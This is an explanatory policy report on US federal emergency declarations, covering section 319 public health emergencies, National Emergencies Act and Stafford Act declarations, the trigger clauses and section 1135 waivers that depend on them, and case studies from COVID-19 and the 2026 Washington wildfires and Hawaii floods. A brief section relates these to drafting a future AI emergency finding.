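# What a US public health emergency declaration switches on, and what an AI emergency finding should trigger

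## The three federal emergency declarations and how other laws refer to them

In the United States, a public health emergency (PHE) is the legal state that begins when the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), who heads the federal health department, formally determines that one exists. The determination is a short document; the last renewal of the COVID-19 emergency (HHS, 2023) consisted of one sentence, a date and a signature. Most of the legal effects come from other statutes, spending laws and agency rules that refer to the determination. While it is in effect, drug distributors can skip some record-keeping and officials can relax certain rules for hospitals. During the pandemic, states also received extra federal money. A single finding about a disease or a storm can therefore have many legal consequences, and somebody has to decide which ones it should have.

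If too little depends on the finding, officials in a fast-moving crisis have to go back to Congress for powers they need within days. Making too much depend on it turns the decision to end the emergency into a decision about people's health coverage, and the state of the disease may have little influence on it.

Of the three federal emergency declarations discussed here, the health secretary makes one, under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act. The President makes the other two, under the National Emergencies Act (NEA) and the Stafford Act. Each is legally independent of the others, and the government used all three for COVID-19.

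### The section 319 determination

The Secretary alone decides, after consulting whatever public health officials the Secretary thinks necessary. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the Secretary must find either that a disease or disorder presents a public health emergency or that one "otherwise exists", with significant outbreaks and bioterrorist attacks as examples. This test is close to circular. The spring 2022 *Primer* on these emergencies from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, found no law or rule that sets a threshold of urgency or severity.

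Secretaries have used that latitude mostly for weather. The American Action Forum counted four nationwide PHEs since 2005 (H1N1 influenza, Zika, opioids and COVID-19), compared with roughly 30 weather events. The list kept by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the emergency arm of HHS, shows the same pattern in 2026, with typhoons in Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands, flooding in Hawaii, and wildfires in Washington State.

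A determination lasts 90 days unless the Secretary first declares that the emergency is over. The Secretary can renew it for another 90 days, on the same facts or new ones, and section 319 sets no limit on the number of renewals. Each determination and renewal requires written notice to Congress within 48 hours. The legal effects can also apply retroactively. ASPR's *HHS Declares Public Health Emergencies for Florida, Alabama following Hurricane Isaias* (2026) records that the Secretary acted on October 13, 2026, with effect from October 6 in Florida and October 7 in Alabama.

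The Secretary can keep a PHE in place for years by renewing it. An acting Secretary first determined that the opioid crisis was a PHE on October 26, 2017. HHS's *Renewal of Determination that a Public Health Emergency Exists* (2026) extended it from March 17, 2026, and ASPR lists a further renewal that June. Section 319 requires the Secretary to notify Congress but doesn't give Congress a vote, so Congress has to pass a law to end a PHE over the Secretary's objection. On January 31, 2023, the House passed a bill to end the COVID-19 PHE on enactment, but the PHE continued until May.

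### The National Emergencies Act declaration

Congress passed the *National Emergencies Act* (1976) to limit presidential emergency powers. The Act lets the President declare a national emergency without defining one, and its safeguards are procedural. The President must publish the proclamation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and send it to Congress. He must also name the provisions of law that he or other officials intend to use, and nobody can use the emergency powers in a provision until he names it.

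A national emergency declaration makes available only the powers the President names. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act, Stafford Act* (2020) lists 117 sections of federal law that a national emergency could activate. President Trump's COVID-19 proclamation named one provision, the Social Security Act section that lets the HHS Secretary waive certain health insurance and privacy rules. Later orders added seven more authorities, on matters such as import duties and the recall of retired Coast Guard members, according to *Federal Emergency and Major Disaster Declarations for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Lee, Lister and colleagues, 2021). A section 319 determination involves no such selection, so any clause that needs only a PHE becomes usable at once.

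A national emergency ends on its anniversary unless the President publishes a notice of continuation in the 90 days before. The President can also end it earlier by proclamation, or Congress can by joint resolution. Ending an emergency is harder for Congress now than under the original 1976 law, which let the two houses do it without the President's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional, so Congress switched to joint resolutions in 1985. The President can veto those, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

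The Act also directs each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on whether the emergency should end. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had never met to consider such a vote under that deadline before 2019. The annual expiry date has also done little to limit how long emergencies last, because one notice is enough to extend an emergency for another year. In July 2020, 36 national emergencies were in effect, some of them decades old.

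### The Stafford Act declaration

The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-aid law, lets the President declare an emergency or a major disaster. An emergency requires a judgment that federal help is needed to supplement state and local efforts to save lives, protect property, health and safety, or avert a catastrophe. A major disaster is defined more narrowly and covers natural catastrophes, as well as fires, floods and explosions of any cause. In each case, the damage must be severe enough to justify federal aid on top of state and local resources.

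A governor or tribal chief executive normally has to request an emergency or major disaster declaration before the President can make one. *How a Disaster Gets Declared*, from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), explains that the request must be based on a finding that the situation is beyond state and local capacity. The President can declare an emergency without a request only where the federal government has primary responsibility, and can never declare a major disaster without one. FEMA gives a limit of $5 million for a single emergency, with a report to Congress if spending exceeds it. A major disaster declaration makes a much wider range of programs available, including permanent rebuilding.

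The COVID-19 declarations went beyond earlier uses of these categories. Earlier Presidents had declared emergencies without a request in particular places, usually where an event had destroyed federal property. Lee and colleagues cite the 1995 bombing of the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City. On March 13, 2020, President Trump declared an emergency for the whole country without a request. He then approved major disaster requests from all 50 states, although the definition of a major disaster does not expressly mention disease and no President had declared one for an infectious disease before. A written test limits declarations less than its wording suggests when the official applying it and the governors asking for help want the same outcome.

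Stafford Act declarations have no expiry date. FEMA sets an "incident period", the interval in which the harm occurred, and aid generally covers only losses and costs from that time. The incident period for a hurricane might be five days, though payments can continue for years afterward. The declaration closes only when every project under it has closed. The Congressional Research Service's *Closing the Incident Period for the Stafford Act Declaration* (2023) describes the COVID-19 incident period, which began on January 20, 2020, as the longest in FEMA's history. FEMA planned to keep paying for funerals after that period closed, through September 2025.

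### Medicare, Medicaid and the federal matching rate

Many of the largest consequences of a PHE involve public health insurance. Medicare is the federal program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities or kidney failure. Its rules are national, and hospitals must meet them to receive Medicare payments.

Medicaid covers people with low incomes, including many nursing-home residents. Each state runs its own Medicaid program under federal rules, and the state and federal governments share the cost. The Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) works similarly for children whose families earn too much for Medicaid but may struggle to afford private insurance.

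The federal matching rate, officially FMAP, is the share of a state's Medicaid spending that the federal government pays. A formula based on income per person gives poorer states a higher rate, and no state's regular rate falls below 50 percent. In 2020 Congress added 6.2 percentage points for the length of the COVID-19 PHE, on condition that states keep almost everyone enrolled. With that increase, a state with a regular rate of 60 percent would get back $66.20 of every $100 it spent on care, instead of $60.

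### Four kinds of link

A trigger clause is the wording in a law or rule that makes a consequence depend on a declaration. The consequence, whether it is a power, a waiver, a payment or a duty, is a downstream authority. Lee and colleagues separate "triggered" authorities, which take effect automatically, from "activated" ones, which become available but which somebody still has to invoke. That distinction is useful, but it leaves out who wrote the clause and whether it was meant to be temporary, and both matter when an emergency ends. Adding them gives four kinds of link:

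- An effect that follows automatically. Once a PHE exists, federal drug-tracing rules stop applying to distribution that addresses the emergency, as ASPR's *A Public Health Emergency Declaration* explains.
- A power that an official may then choose to use. The HHS Secretary may extend a reporting deadline if the PHE has left people unable to meet it.
- A temporary law that lasts as long as the emergency. The CARES Act, a 2020 relief law, let certain Homeland Security health workers practice anywhere in the country until the COVID-19 incident period closed.
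- An agency rule or order that the agency itself chose to tie to the emergency. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wrote its order for expelling migrants at the border so that it would lapse with the COVID-19 PHE.

In practice, these links differ in who can undo them. If a statute makes an effect automatic, only Congress can remove the link. If a statute gives an official a discretionary power, the official can choose not to use it. A temporary law expires when the emergency ends, even if no one has reviewed how the program is working, and Congress must pass another law to keep it. An agency can revise its own order. The CDC created the link in its border order itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Effects of Terminating the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) PHE and NEA Declarations* (2023) points out that the statute behind the order required neither a PHE nor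 a national emergency.

Published counts of emergency powers omit many of these links. A 2020 Congressional Research Service survey listed 95 authorities under the Stafford Act and only 16 under section 319, which makes the health declaration look minor. But the survey covered only the U.S. Code and left out laws written for a single emergency, as well as agency rules and orders. Many measures during COVID-19 depended on these last two kinds of link. Relief laws tied measures on food aid, telecommunications, employment and veterans' affairs to the PHE. By 2023 the Congressional Research Service was warning that it might be hard to tell how ending the PHE would affect any particular program.

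Some powers that seem to follow from a PHE do not depend on it. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Declaration Q&As* explains that the Secretary needs a different declaration before regulators can authorize emergency use of an unapproved drug or test, and another to shield the makers and users of medical countermeasures from lawsuits. Each is a separate finding with its own criteria. These findings are easy to confuse with a PHE because several statutes also call them a "public health emergency."

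### The COVID-19 declarations, 2020 to 2023

The pandemic is the main test of all these links, so the order of events matters. The 2020 dates come from Lee and colleagues, and the 2023 dates come from HHS, the Congressional Research Service and FEMA's *Major Disaster Declarations and Related Determinations* (2023).

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 31, 2020 | HHS Secretary Azar | Section 319 determination, effective from January 27 |
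| February 4, 2020 | HHS Secretary Azar | Separate finding for emergency use of medical products |
| March 10, 2020 | HHS Secretary Azar | Separate finding for protection from lawsuits |
| March 13, 2020 | President Trump | NEA declaration, effective from March 1, and nationwide Stafford Act emergency; major disaster declarations for every state followed |
| February 9, 2023 | HHS Secretary Becerra | Thirteenth and last renewal of the PHE, effective February 11 |
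| April 10, 2023 | Congress and President Biden | Joint resolution ending the NEA declaration |
| May 11, 2023 | HHS and FEMA | End of the PHE; close of all COVID-19 incident periods |

Secretary Becerra renewed the PHE on January 11, 2023, which would have carried it into April. He renewed it again a month later, restarting the 90 days so that they ran out on May 11, the date the administration had announced for the end of the emergency. The border order ended the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Potential Stafford Act Assistance for Migration Activity* (2023). The national emergency ended a month before the others because Congress had acted on its own.

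### Why AI emergency planners study this system

Officials who work with these declarations have to find out what a declaration switches on, and pair it with a second one where a power requires two. They also have to decide which programs to tie to the emergency, and eventually end it without leaving the people who rely on those programs unsupported.

People planning for AI emergencies will face the same problems. As of early December 2026, US law has no AI emergency finding, meaning an official determination that an AI system or an AI-caused event is an emergency with legal effects, although bills to regulate advanced AI are pending in Congress. Anyone drafting such a finding will need to decide who makes it, on what test and for how long, and then how to link each consequence to it. Drafters can learn from the health system's long record of such choices, including its use of a test with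 no fixed threshold, which an AI finding might well share. Congress and the agencies built that system piecemeal, adding one trigger clause after another. A new AI finding would start with no such clauses, so its drafters could review the whole list before anyone made the first declaration.

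## Finding what a public health emergency determination switches on by itself

A section 319 determination doesn't list the powers it makes available. Anyone who wants a list has to search federal law for trigger clauses that refer to the determination, then check what else each clause requires. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) published the best-documented attempt at such a list in July 2020, in *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act, Stafford Act, and Public Health Service Act*.

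### Searching the U.S. Code

The CRS attorneys first searched the U.S. Code in Westlaw, a commercial legal database, for "public health" within five words of "emergency." They then used Westlaw's citation tool to find every provision that cross-references section 319, and searched separately for provisions that mention it by number. After comparing the results with other inventories, they removed laws that give the executive branch no new power when a PHE begins.

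That last step excluded many laws. One requires HHS to keep the Department of Homeland Security, the Justice Department and the FBI informed during a PHE, but gives officials no new powers. The attorneys also excluded exceptions that benefit only private parties, measures to prepare for future emergencies, laws that applied only to COVID-19, and laws that mention a public health emergency but don't require a section 319 determination.

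This left 16 sections of the Code, compared with 117 for an NEA declaration. The gap is weak evidence of which declaration does more in practice, because the President must still name each NEA power before using it.

The count of 16 also depends heavily on the exclusion rules. The first version of the Congressional Research Service's list, from June 2020, had 33 sections. It included laws that mention a public health emergency without tying it to section 319, such as the one that lets Congress's physician order a quarantine in the Capitol. Six weeks later, the Service moved those laws into footnotes to make the list more precise.

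The shorter list of 16 is inconsistent about a law on military veterinarians, which appears in the table and also in a footnote as an example of what the attorneys excluded. Another entry, section 1135 of the Social Security Act, requires a presidential declaration in addition to a PHE, so a section 319 determination alone is enough for at most 15 entries. Some of the others don't need a PHE at all. For example, the HHS Secretary can send officers of the Commissioned Corps, the uniformed public health service, to any emergency the Secretary considers appropriate.

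### What a Code search leaves out

The CRS attorneys searched only the Code because, they wrote, a search of every law ever enacted would have been "a daunting undertaking." Some trigger clauses sit outside it:

- **Uncodified laws.** A 2022 law requires the HHS Secretary to consult every quarter with noncontiguous states and territories during any PHE. Counsel Stack's *Public health emergencies* prints it as a note under section 319, because it has no section number of its own in the Code.
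- **Regulations.** A federal personnel rule lets HHS hire people for up to a year without the usual competition when an emergency makes the posts urgent.
- **Agency policy.** The General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, lets state and local governments use federal grant money to buy from its supply schedules during a PHE, according to ASPR.
- **State law.** Each state decides whether a doctor licensed elsewhere may treat patients there. The American Action Forum points out that this holds even when HHS has waived the matching federal requirement.

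These omissions matter in practice. An earlier inventory, *Opioid Crisis* (2018) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, lists 17 authorities available in a public health emergency. Between the opioid determination in October 2017 and July 2018, officials had used three of them, none of which is among CRS's 16 sections.

HHS used one of these powers to quickly survey more than 13,000 health care providers about prescribing buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, without a White House budget office review. That power is in section 319 itself, and CRS described it in a footnote but didn't count it. HHS used another to waive public notice periods for Medicaid experiments in Louisiana and New Hampshire. That power comes from a regulation, so it doesn't appear in a search of the US Code. The National Institutes of Health also sped up research funding under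 a law that CRS had excluded because it depends on a separate finding about the disease.

GAO's total of 17 doesn't answer the same question any better, because it includes section 319's own powers, two regulations, and four authorities that officials may be able to use without a section 319 determination. GAO's record of how the authorities were used is more informative. HHS officials said they had never used six of the 17 in the way the law provides for a PHE. They considered five of the 17 irrelevant to opioids, because those suited short emergencies or damaged buildings. No state or other eligible body had asked for three others. A long list of downstream authorities can therefore make a determination seem to change more than it will.

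CRS's July 2020 count for section 319 appears to be its latest, but Congress has added to section 319 since then, so a current list requires a new search. For national emergencies, Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, more recently counted 137 provisions. The Brennan Center for Justice, where Goitein co-directed a program, had already counted 136 by 2019 using broader criteria than CRS, so the difference of 20 from CRS's count doesn't mean Congress added 20 powers in five years.

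### The powers inside section 319

Once a PHE exists, section 319 lets the Secretary "take such action as may be appropriate," including making grants, signing contracts and investigating the cause or treatment of a disease. This power is narrower than it sounds, because ASPR describes it as action "consistent with other authorities" and the Secretary also needs money to use it.

Section 319 establishes a Public Health Emergency Fund for that purpose, but it has been nearly empty for years. GAO found that it held about $57,000 in 2018, and officials said they had last used it in 1993, for a hantavirus outbreak. In 2022, the American Action Forum traced the fund's last appropriation to fiscal year 2000. Since 2019, the Secretary has also been able to use the fund for a potential emergency, without determining that one exists.

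The other powers are narrower, and most have conditions of their own. PolicyRisk's *Public Health Emergencies* reproduces the text as of April 2026.

The HHS Secretary can extend deadlines for data and reports due under any law that HHS administers, and can waive the penalties for missing them. Each time, the Secretary must notify Congress and publish a notice. HHS told GAO in 2018 that it had never used this power.

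**Reassigned state staff.** A governor or tribal organization can ask to move health workers paid partly by federal public health programs onto emergency work. The request must include an assurance that the available workforce can't handle the emergency and a list of the programs that would lose staff. Approval lasts 30 days unless the Secretary extends it, and workers can normally refuse reassignment.

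This power also has its own expiry date, which Congress has moved eight times since September 2023, most recently to December 31, 2026. In 2025 the power lapsed after September 30, and Congress didn't renew it until November 12. A PHE can thus be in effect after a power attached to it has expired, so the Secretary's renewal of the determination doesn't guarantee that the power is available.

**Paperwork rules.** The Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to justify their requests for information from the public, usually with a review by the White House budget office. The Secretary can waive the Act for voluntary requests after finding that the emergency makes a waiver necessary. The waiver starts when HHS posts it online and can't outlast the PHE and the immediate review that follows. The Secretary can also waive the Act before a PHE exists, if a disease is significantly likely to become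 one.

**Direct hiring.** Since December 2022, the Secretary has been able to appoint up to 500 people a year without the usual civil service procedures, 400 of them for critical needs and 100 where candidates are scarce. This power expires in September 2028. It applies only in fiscal years when the Secretary makes a new determination, and renewals don't count. Congress could write the same limit into other trigger clauses, so that renewing an old emergency wouldn't automatically renew every power tied to it.

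### Powers and duties in other laws

The main consequences outside section 319 include examples of all four kinds of link.

| Consequence | Kind of link | Conditions besides the PHE |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of critical medical devices must report coming shortages | Automatic | None for life-supporting devices; an HHS determination for some others |
| Medicare can pay more for a drug whose price has jumped | HHS Secretary's choice | Documented trouble getting the drug, and a price rise that the usual formula hasn't caught |
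| The CDC can draw on an infectious disease reserve fund | Official's choice | An infectious disease, and money in the fund |
| Employee benefit plans can get later deadlines | Labor Secretary's choice | A decision by the Labor Secretary to postpone |
| HIV care programs can get waivers of grant rules | HHS Secretary's choice | The waiver must improve the health and safety of patients and the public |
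| Mental health and addiction programs can get waivers of grant rules | HHS Secretary's choice, state by state | The circumstances must reasonably require it |
| Laboratories had to report every COVID-19 test result | Temporary law | None; the duty lasted until the COVID-19 PHE ended |
| Medicaid experiments can skip public notice periods | Agency rule | The experiment must address the emergency |

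The Medicare power deals with a delay in the payment formula. Medicare pays for most drugs that doctors administer, such as injections and infusions, according to the manufacturer's average sales price. Manufacturers report that price every quarter, and ASPR explains that a sale takes two quarters to affect the payment rate. If a shortage doubled a drug's price in January, Medicare's payment wouldn't reflect the increase until July, and a clinic would lose money on each dose in the meantime. During a PHE the Secretary can, without writing a new regulation, use the wholesale price or another reasonable measure until the usual formula reflects the new price. The text published by GovInfo bars courts from reviewing payment amounts set under the section. As of 2018, HHS had never used the power.

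Under several of these laws, powers can become available without a section 319 determination. The CDC can also draw on the reserve fund (the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund) if the Secretary finds that an infectious disease emergency could be imminent and could threaten national security or Americans' health. The HIV waivers become available under a PHE, a Stafford Act declaration or an NEA declaration, and HHS used them after Hurricanes Irma and Maria in 2017. Ending a PHE therefore removes such powers only if none of the other conditions is met.

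A PHE finding by the HHS Secretary lets the Labor Secretary postpone certain deadlines under the law that governs private employers' pension and health plans. The Labor Secretary still decides whether to do so. The law already allowed postponements after a presidentially declared disaster, a terrorist attack or military action, and Congress added PHEs to that list in the CARES Act of March 2020.

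HHS officials told GAO that the mental health waivers are generally meant for cases in which an earthquake or hurricane has destroyed a health department's building and its grant records. As of 2018, HHS had never used them.

### Powers that rest on other findings

People often credit a section 319 determination with powers that it doesn't give. CRS's June 2020 table included emergency use authorizations and protection from lawsuits under the PREP Act, and the July revision moved both to footnotes. The American Action Forum also describes a formal PHE declaration as one possible trigger for emergency use authorizations. The actual requirements are as follows:

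- Emergency use authorizations for unapproved medical products need their own declaration, which can rest on a potential emergency as well as an actual one.
- The PREP Act's protection from lawsuits over medical countermeasures needs another declaration, which can rest on a credible risk of a future emergency.
- The Defense Production Act, which President Trump invoked in March 2020 to prioritize medical supplies, needs no emergency declaration, although a national emergency lifts some of its requirements.

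Ending a PHE doesn't by itself end any of these.

### Testing one clause: notices of device shortages

Congress passed the device-shortage law as part of the CARES Act. In the version on FindLaw, a manufacturer has to notify the Secretary of certain supply problems "during, or in advance of," a public health emergency under section 319.

The manufacturer of a covered device must report if it is permanently ending production, or if an interruption is likely to meaningfully disrupt the U.S. supply. The text on PolicyRisk requires at least six months' notice where possible. The clause uses the word "shall," so it imposes a duty on private companies.

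The HHS Secretary decides whether a PHE exists. The reporting duty covers devices that are critical to public health during a PHE, including life-supporting equipment and devices for emergency care or surgery. It also covers any device for which the Secretary determines that information about supply problems is needed. A ventilator maker must report whether or not the Secretary makes that determination.

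CRS's table describes only the route through the Secretary's determination. Someone relying on it could reasonably conclude that nothing happens until the Secretary acts, which is wrong for the equipment that matters most in a crisis.

**When it lapses.** This is the hardest part to determine, because the duty applies "in advance of" a PHE as well as during one. A manufacturer can't know whether the Secretary will declare a PHE six months from now. Read broadly, the duty never stops, since any day might come before the next emergency. The end of the COVID-19 PHE in May 2023 didn't settle the question. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which receives the notices, withdrew its COVID-19 guidance. But FDA's *Medical Device Supply Chain and Shortages*, a page archived that August, described its newer guidance as the baseline for notices during or in advance of any PHE.

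The clause also refers to "a" public health emergency without specifying which one. HHS was still renewing the opioid public health emergency in 2026, so on a literal reading, that emergency could keep the duty in force for a maker of surgical equipment.

A narrower reading fits the whole law better. The law separately allows the Secretary to receive voluntary notices about life-supporting and other critical devices, and that provision would have little purpose if manufacturers always had to report. But the narrower reading still doesn't give a company a clear date on which the duty starts or ends, so a cautious manufacturer would probably report anyway.

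A neighboring law on drug shortages uses section 319 differently. The text published by GovInfo requires makers of life-supporting and certain other important drugs to give notice whether or not a PHE exists. It refers to section 319 only to help define which drugs the law covers. A search for section 319 would return both laws, and a researcher would have to read them to learn that a drug maker's duty can continue after the PHE ends.

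## Pairing two declarations to waive Medicare and Medicaid rules

A flood or fire can prevent a hospital from following some of the federal rules on which its Medicare payments depend. A hospital that moves patients into a conference room, or brings in a doctor licensed only in a neighboring state, could lose its payment and face penalties. Section 1135 of the Social Security Act lets the HHS Secretary temporarily set such rules aside through a section 1135 waiver. The Secretary can use this power only while two declarations by different officials, called paired declarations, are both in force, so a PHE alone isn't enough.

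### Where and when the declarations overlap

The Secretary can act only in an "emergency area" and during an "emergency period." In the text published by the Social Security Administration's *Authority to Waive Requirements During National Emergencies*, the area is the place where two things exist, and the period is the time during which they exist:

- an emergency or disaster that the President has declared under the NEA or the Stafford Act
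- a PHE that the Secretary has declared under section 319

The waivers therefore apply only in the smaller of the two declared areas and start no earlier than the later of the two starting dates. Secretary Azar dated the COVID-19 public health emergency back to January 27, 2020, but President Trump dated the national emergency back only to March 1. The waivers reached back to March 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 1135 Waivers and COVID-19* (2020).

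The definition doesn't expressly require the two declarations to concern the same event. Read literally, it would let a PHE for a hurricane be paired with any of the dozens of national emergencies in force. The NEA mostly prevents this by requiring the President to name each power to be used. The rules for ending a waiver also refer to the "applicable" declaration, which suggests that Congress meant both declarations to cover a single event.

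### What the Secretary may waive or modify

The Secretary may act only as far as necessary for two purposes. One is to make sure people enrolled in Medicare, Medicaid and CHIP can get enough care in the emergency area. The other is to pay and protect providers who deliver care in good faith but can't comply with a rule, unless they commit fraud or abuse.

Section 1135 lets the Secretary waive only requirements in listed categories. MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, explains in *Section 1135 waivers* that a waiver can't be used to pay for services the programs don't otherwise cover or to change state requirements.

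| Rule | What a waiver can allow | Special limits |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for taking part in the programs, and pre-approval of care | Treating patients in space not normally used for care | None beyond the general ones |
| State licensing of health workers | Federal payment for a doctor licensed in another state | No state in the emergency area may have barred the doctor |
| Duty to screen and stabilize emergency patients (EMTALA) | Sending people elsewhere for screening, or transferring an unstable patient | 72 hours, except in a pandemic; no discrimination by ability to pay |
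| Limits on doctors' referrals to businesses they have financial ties with (the Stark law) | Relief from penalties | None beyond the general ones |
| Deadlines | A later date | The Secretary can modify a deadline but not waive it |
| Payment limits for care outside a private Medicare plan's network | Use of out-of-network providers | Members should pay no extra, where possible |
| Three health privacy rules (HIPAA) | Speaking with a patient's family without first getting the patient's agreement | 72 hours; no discrimination by ability to pay |

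In 2020 Congress added another category, for telehealth.

The 72 hours begin when a hospital puts its disaster protocol into effect, so they can end at different times for hospitals in the same emergency. In a pandemic, the emergency-patient waivers, but not the privacy waivers, can last as long as ordinary section 1135 waivers. The law firm Hooper Lundy pointed out in 2020 that the COVID-19 privacy waiver lasted only 72 hours at each hospital, while the other waivers initially ran for up to 60 days.

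### Notice, retroactive effect and expiry

Once both declarations exist, the procedure runs as follows:

1. At least two days before using the power in an area, the Secretary notifies Congress. The notice must describe the rules, providers, area and period involved, and the Secretary must certify that the waiver is necessary.
2. The Secretary issues the waiver and may make it retroactive to any date back to the start of the emergency period.
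3. The waiver ends when either declaration ends, or 60 days after its first publication, whichever comes first.
4. The Secretary can extend the 60 days by notice, for up to 60 days at a time, but no extension can outlast either declaration.
5. Within a year after the emergency period, the Secretary reports to Congress on how the approach worked and how to improve it.

Congress receives a notice and a report but does not vote. According to ASPR's *Section 1135 Waivers*, a waiver ends early if the Secretary determines it is no longer necessary.

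The waiver's 60-day periods don't match the 90-day term of a PHE. Under the statute's text, the waiver would lapse if the Secretary renewed the PHE but forgot to extend the waiver.

### Blanket waivers and individual requests

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, handles most of the details of the waivers through three routes.

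A blanket waiver covers every provider of a certain type in the emergency area. CMS issues one when it decides that providers in similar circumstances all need the same relief. As CMS's *Coronavirus Waivers* explains, providers then don't have to apply individually. A provider that needs other relief can send CMS its own request.

States use the third route to change their Medicaid and CHIP programs. According to MACPAC, CMS had approved COVID-19 waivers for every state, the District of Columbia and three territories by April 24, 2020. Forty-eight states had relaxed rules on enrolling providers, and 45 had relaxed prior authorization (advance approval for treatment). None had used section 1135 to relax reporting and oversight rules, although CMS's request form included that option.

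GAO's Senate testimony *Medicare and Medicaid* (2021) reported that CMS had also issued over 200 Medicare waivers in response to COVID-19. GAO's report on provider enrollment, *Medicare*, identified 47 waivers and other flexibilities meant to keep enough providers working and preserve access to care.

Some of these waivers relaxed the checks on who could bill Medicare, including fingerprint-based background checks. GAO found that CMS investigated potential fraud but fell behind on other oversight, and recommended that CMS complete the background checks. The number of new medical equipment suppliers also rose while the requirements were waived. A provider that enrolls during an emergency may keep billing afterward, so ending the waiver doesn't undo everything it allowed.

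### The Washington wildfires of August 2026

The wildfires in eastern Washington show how quickly officials can complete the whole sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 1 | Governor Ferguson declared a state emergency |
| August 2 | Washington asked for a presidential emergency declaration |
| August 4 | President Trump declared a Stafford Act emergency |
| August 5 | Hospitals asked HHS for a PHE and section 1135 waivers |
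| August 7 | Secretary Kennedy determined that a PHE had existed since August 1, and signed the waivers |
| August 10 | The waivers took effect, retroactive to August 1 |
| August 14 | Washington asked CMS for changes to its Medicaid program |
| August 26 | CMS answered the state's request |

Washington state's congressional delegation (2026) also pressed for speed, writing to the President on August 3, the day after the state's request. The President normally needs a governor's request to make a declaration under the Stafford Act, so a governor is often the third official involved in making section 1135 waivers available.

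The PHE determination by Kennedy (2026) covered all of Washington State, but the President's declaration covered only six counties and three tribal nations (Washington Governor's Office, *Governor Ferguson announces federal emergency declaration for devastating wildfires*). The Secretary's waiver, reproduced on the Washington State Hospital Association (WSHA) website, applied only in the area of the President's declaration. A Seattle hospital was therefore outside the waiver's area, even if it took in patients from the fires.

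The President acted on August 4, but the waivers apply from August 1. HHS evidently measures the overlap from the date the emergency began, even if the President signed later. FEMA's emergency period for the fires also began on August 1.

On August 5, WSHA's *Washington State Hospitals Urgent Request for Section 1135 Federal Flexibilities* (2026) listed 23 groups of requests. One hospital had evacuated, staff had lost their homes, and people were leaving residents of small care homes at hospitals even though the residents didn't need hospital care. The hospitals asked to treat patients in tents, to use relatives as interpreters when no professional was reasonably available, and to discharge patients with less paperwork.

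Some requests went beyond what the Secretary could grant. The hospitals wanted the privacy waiver to last for the whole emergency, but section 1135 sets the 72-hour limit and the Secretary's waiver repeats it. They also asked HHS to waive some reporting deadlines permanently, but the Secretary can only modify deadlines temporarily, not waive them.

CMS's list of blanket waivers, *Washington State Wildfires* (2026), is much more specific than the Secretary's waiver. Nursing homes could put beds in dining and activity rooms if residents stayed safe and comfortable. Home health agencies could assess new patients remotely, and had ten business days instead of four to give patients their records. Nursing homes could complete required assessments late but still had to do them, so CMS modified that rule rather than waiving it.

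CMS's *Washington Wildfires 2026 Disaster Relief Request 2* (2026) gave the state's own program extra time to review care plans for some people who receive long-term services. The state still had to finish each delayed review within 12 months of its original due date.

CMS tied other relief to the same waiver. Medicare normally pays for a skilled nursing facility only after a hospital stay of at least three days. In *Findings Concerning Section 1812(f) of the Social Security Act* (2026), the CMS administrator dropped that condition for people affected by the fires, after finding that this wouldn't raise total Medicare spending. The power comes from a different section of the Act, but CMS gave the change the same start and end dates as the section 1135 waiver. A list of what ends with a declaration would therefore have to include this change too.

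### Hawaii's later declaration

Storms and floods struck Hawaii from March 10 to 24, 2026. The President declared a major disaster on April 7 (FEMA, 2026). The second declaration followed on April 21, when Kennedy (2026) signed a determination that a PHE had existed since March 10, 42 days earlier.

Hospitals and nursing homes had therefore dealt with the storms before any federal waiver existed. A retroactive waiver could protect them from penalties, but in March they couldn't have known which rules it would cover. Administrators had to either follow a rule that HHS might later waive or break it and hope for a waiver.

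The wait was longer for changes to the state's Medicaid program. Hawaii asked for them on May 6, and CMS approved them on June 26 in *Hawaii Flooding 2026 Disaster Relief Request 3* (2026). One change let the state postpone, for 30 days after admission, the assessments that federal law requires for some new nursing-home residents. For someone admitted on March 12, the approval came 15 weeks later.

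Retroactive dating also uses up some of the PHE's 90 days. Kennedy (2026) renewed the Hawaii determination effective June 8 and again effective September 6. June 8 is 90 days after March 10, so HHS appears to count from the retroactive date rather than the signing date. By that count, the original determination had 48 days left when the Secretary signed it.

By the same count, Washington's first 90 days would have ended on about October 30. In late November 2026, CMS's *Current emergencies* still listed the Washington fires but showed no renewal, although it did show renewals for Hawaii and for Typhoon Sinlaku in the Pacific territories. If HHS didn't renew the Washington PHE, the waivers ended when it expired, and a provider relying on the list could easily miss that.

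### Emergencies with one declaration missing

During the H1N1 influenza pandemic, HHS determined in April 2009 that a PHE existed, but the Secretary couldn't issue section 1135 waivers without a presidential declaration. President Obama declared a national emergency that October and named section 1135, which allowed the Secretary to issue the waivers.

The opioid PHE has had no paired presidential declaration, so section 1135 waivers haven't been available for it. The mpox PHE, which ran from August 2022 to January 2023, also had no presidential declaration of its own. The COVID-19 national emergency was still in force at the time, but President Trump's proclamation made section 1135 available specifically for the COVID-19 PHE, so it didn't cover mpox.

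Neither declaration was in effect during the Change Healthcare cyberattack. On February 21, 2024, hackers attacked the company, a unit of UnitedHealth Group that processed claims and drug approvals for thousands of pharmacies, hospitals and other providers. The resulting shutdown cut off payments that providers depended on. The American Hospital Association told Congress that the government had limited tools because neither a public health emergency nor a national emergency had been declared.

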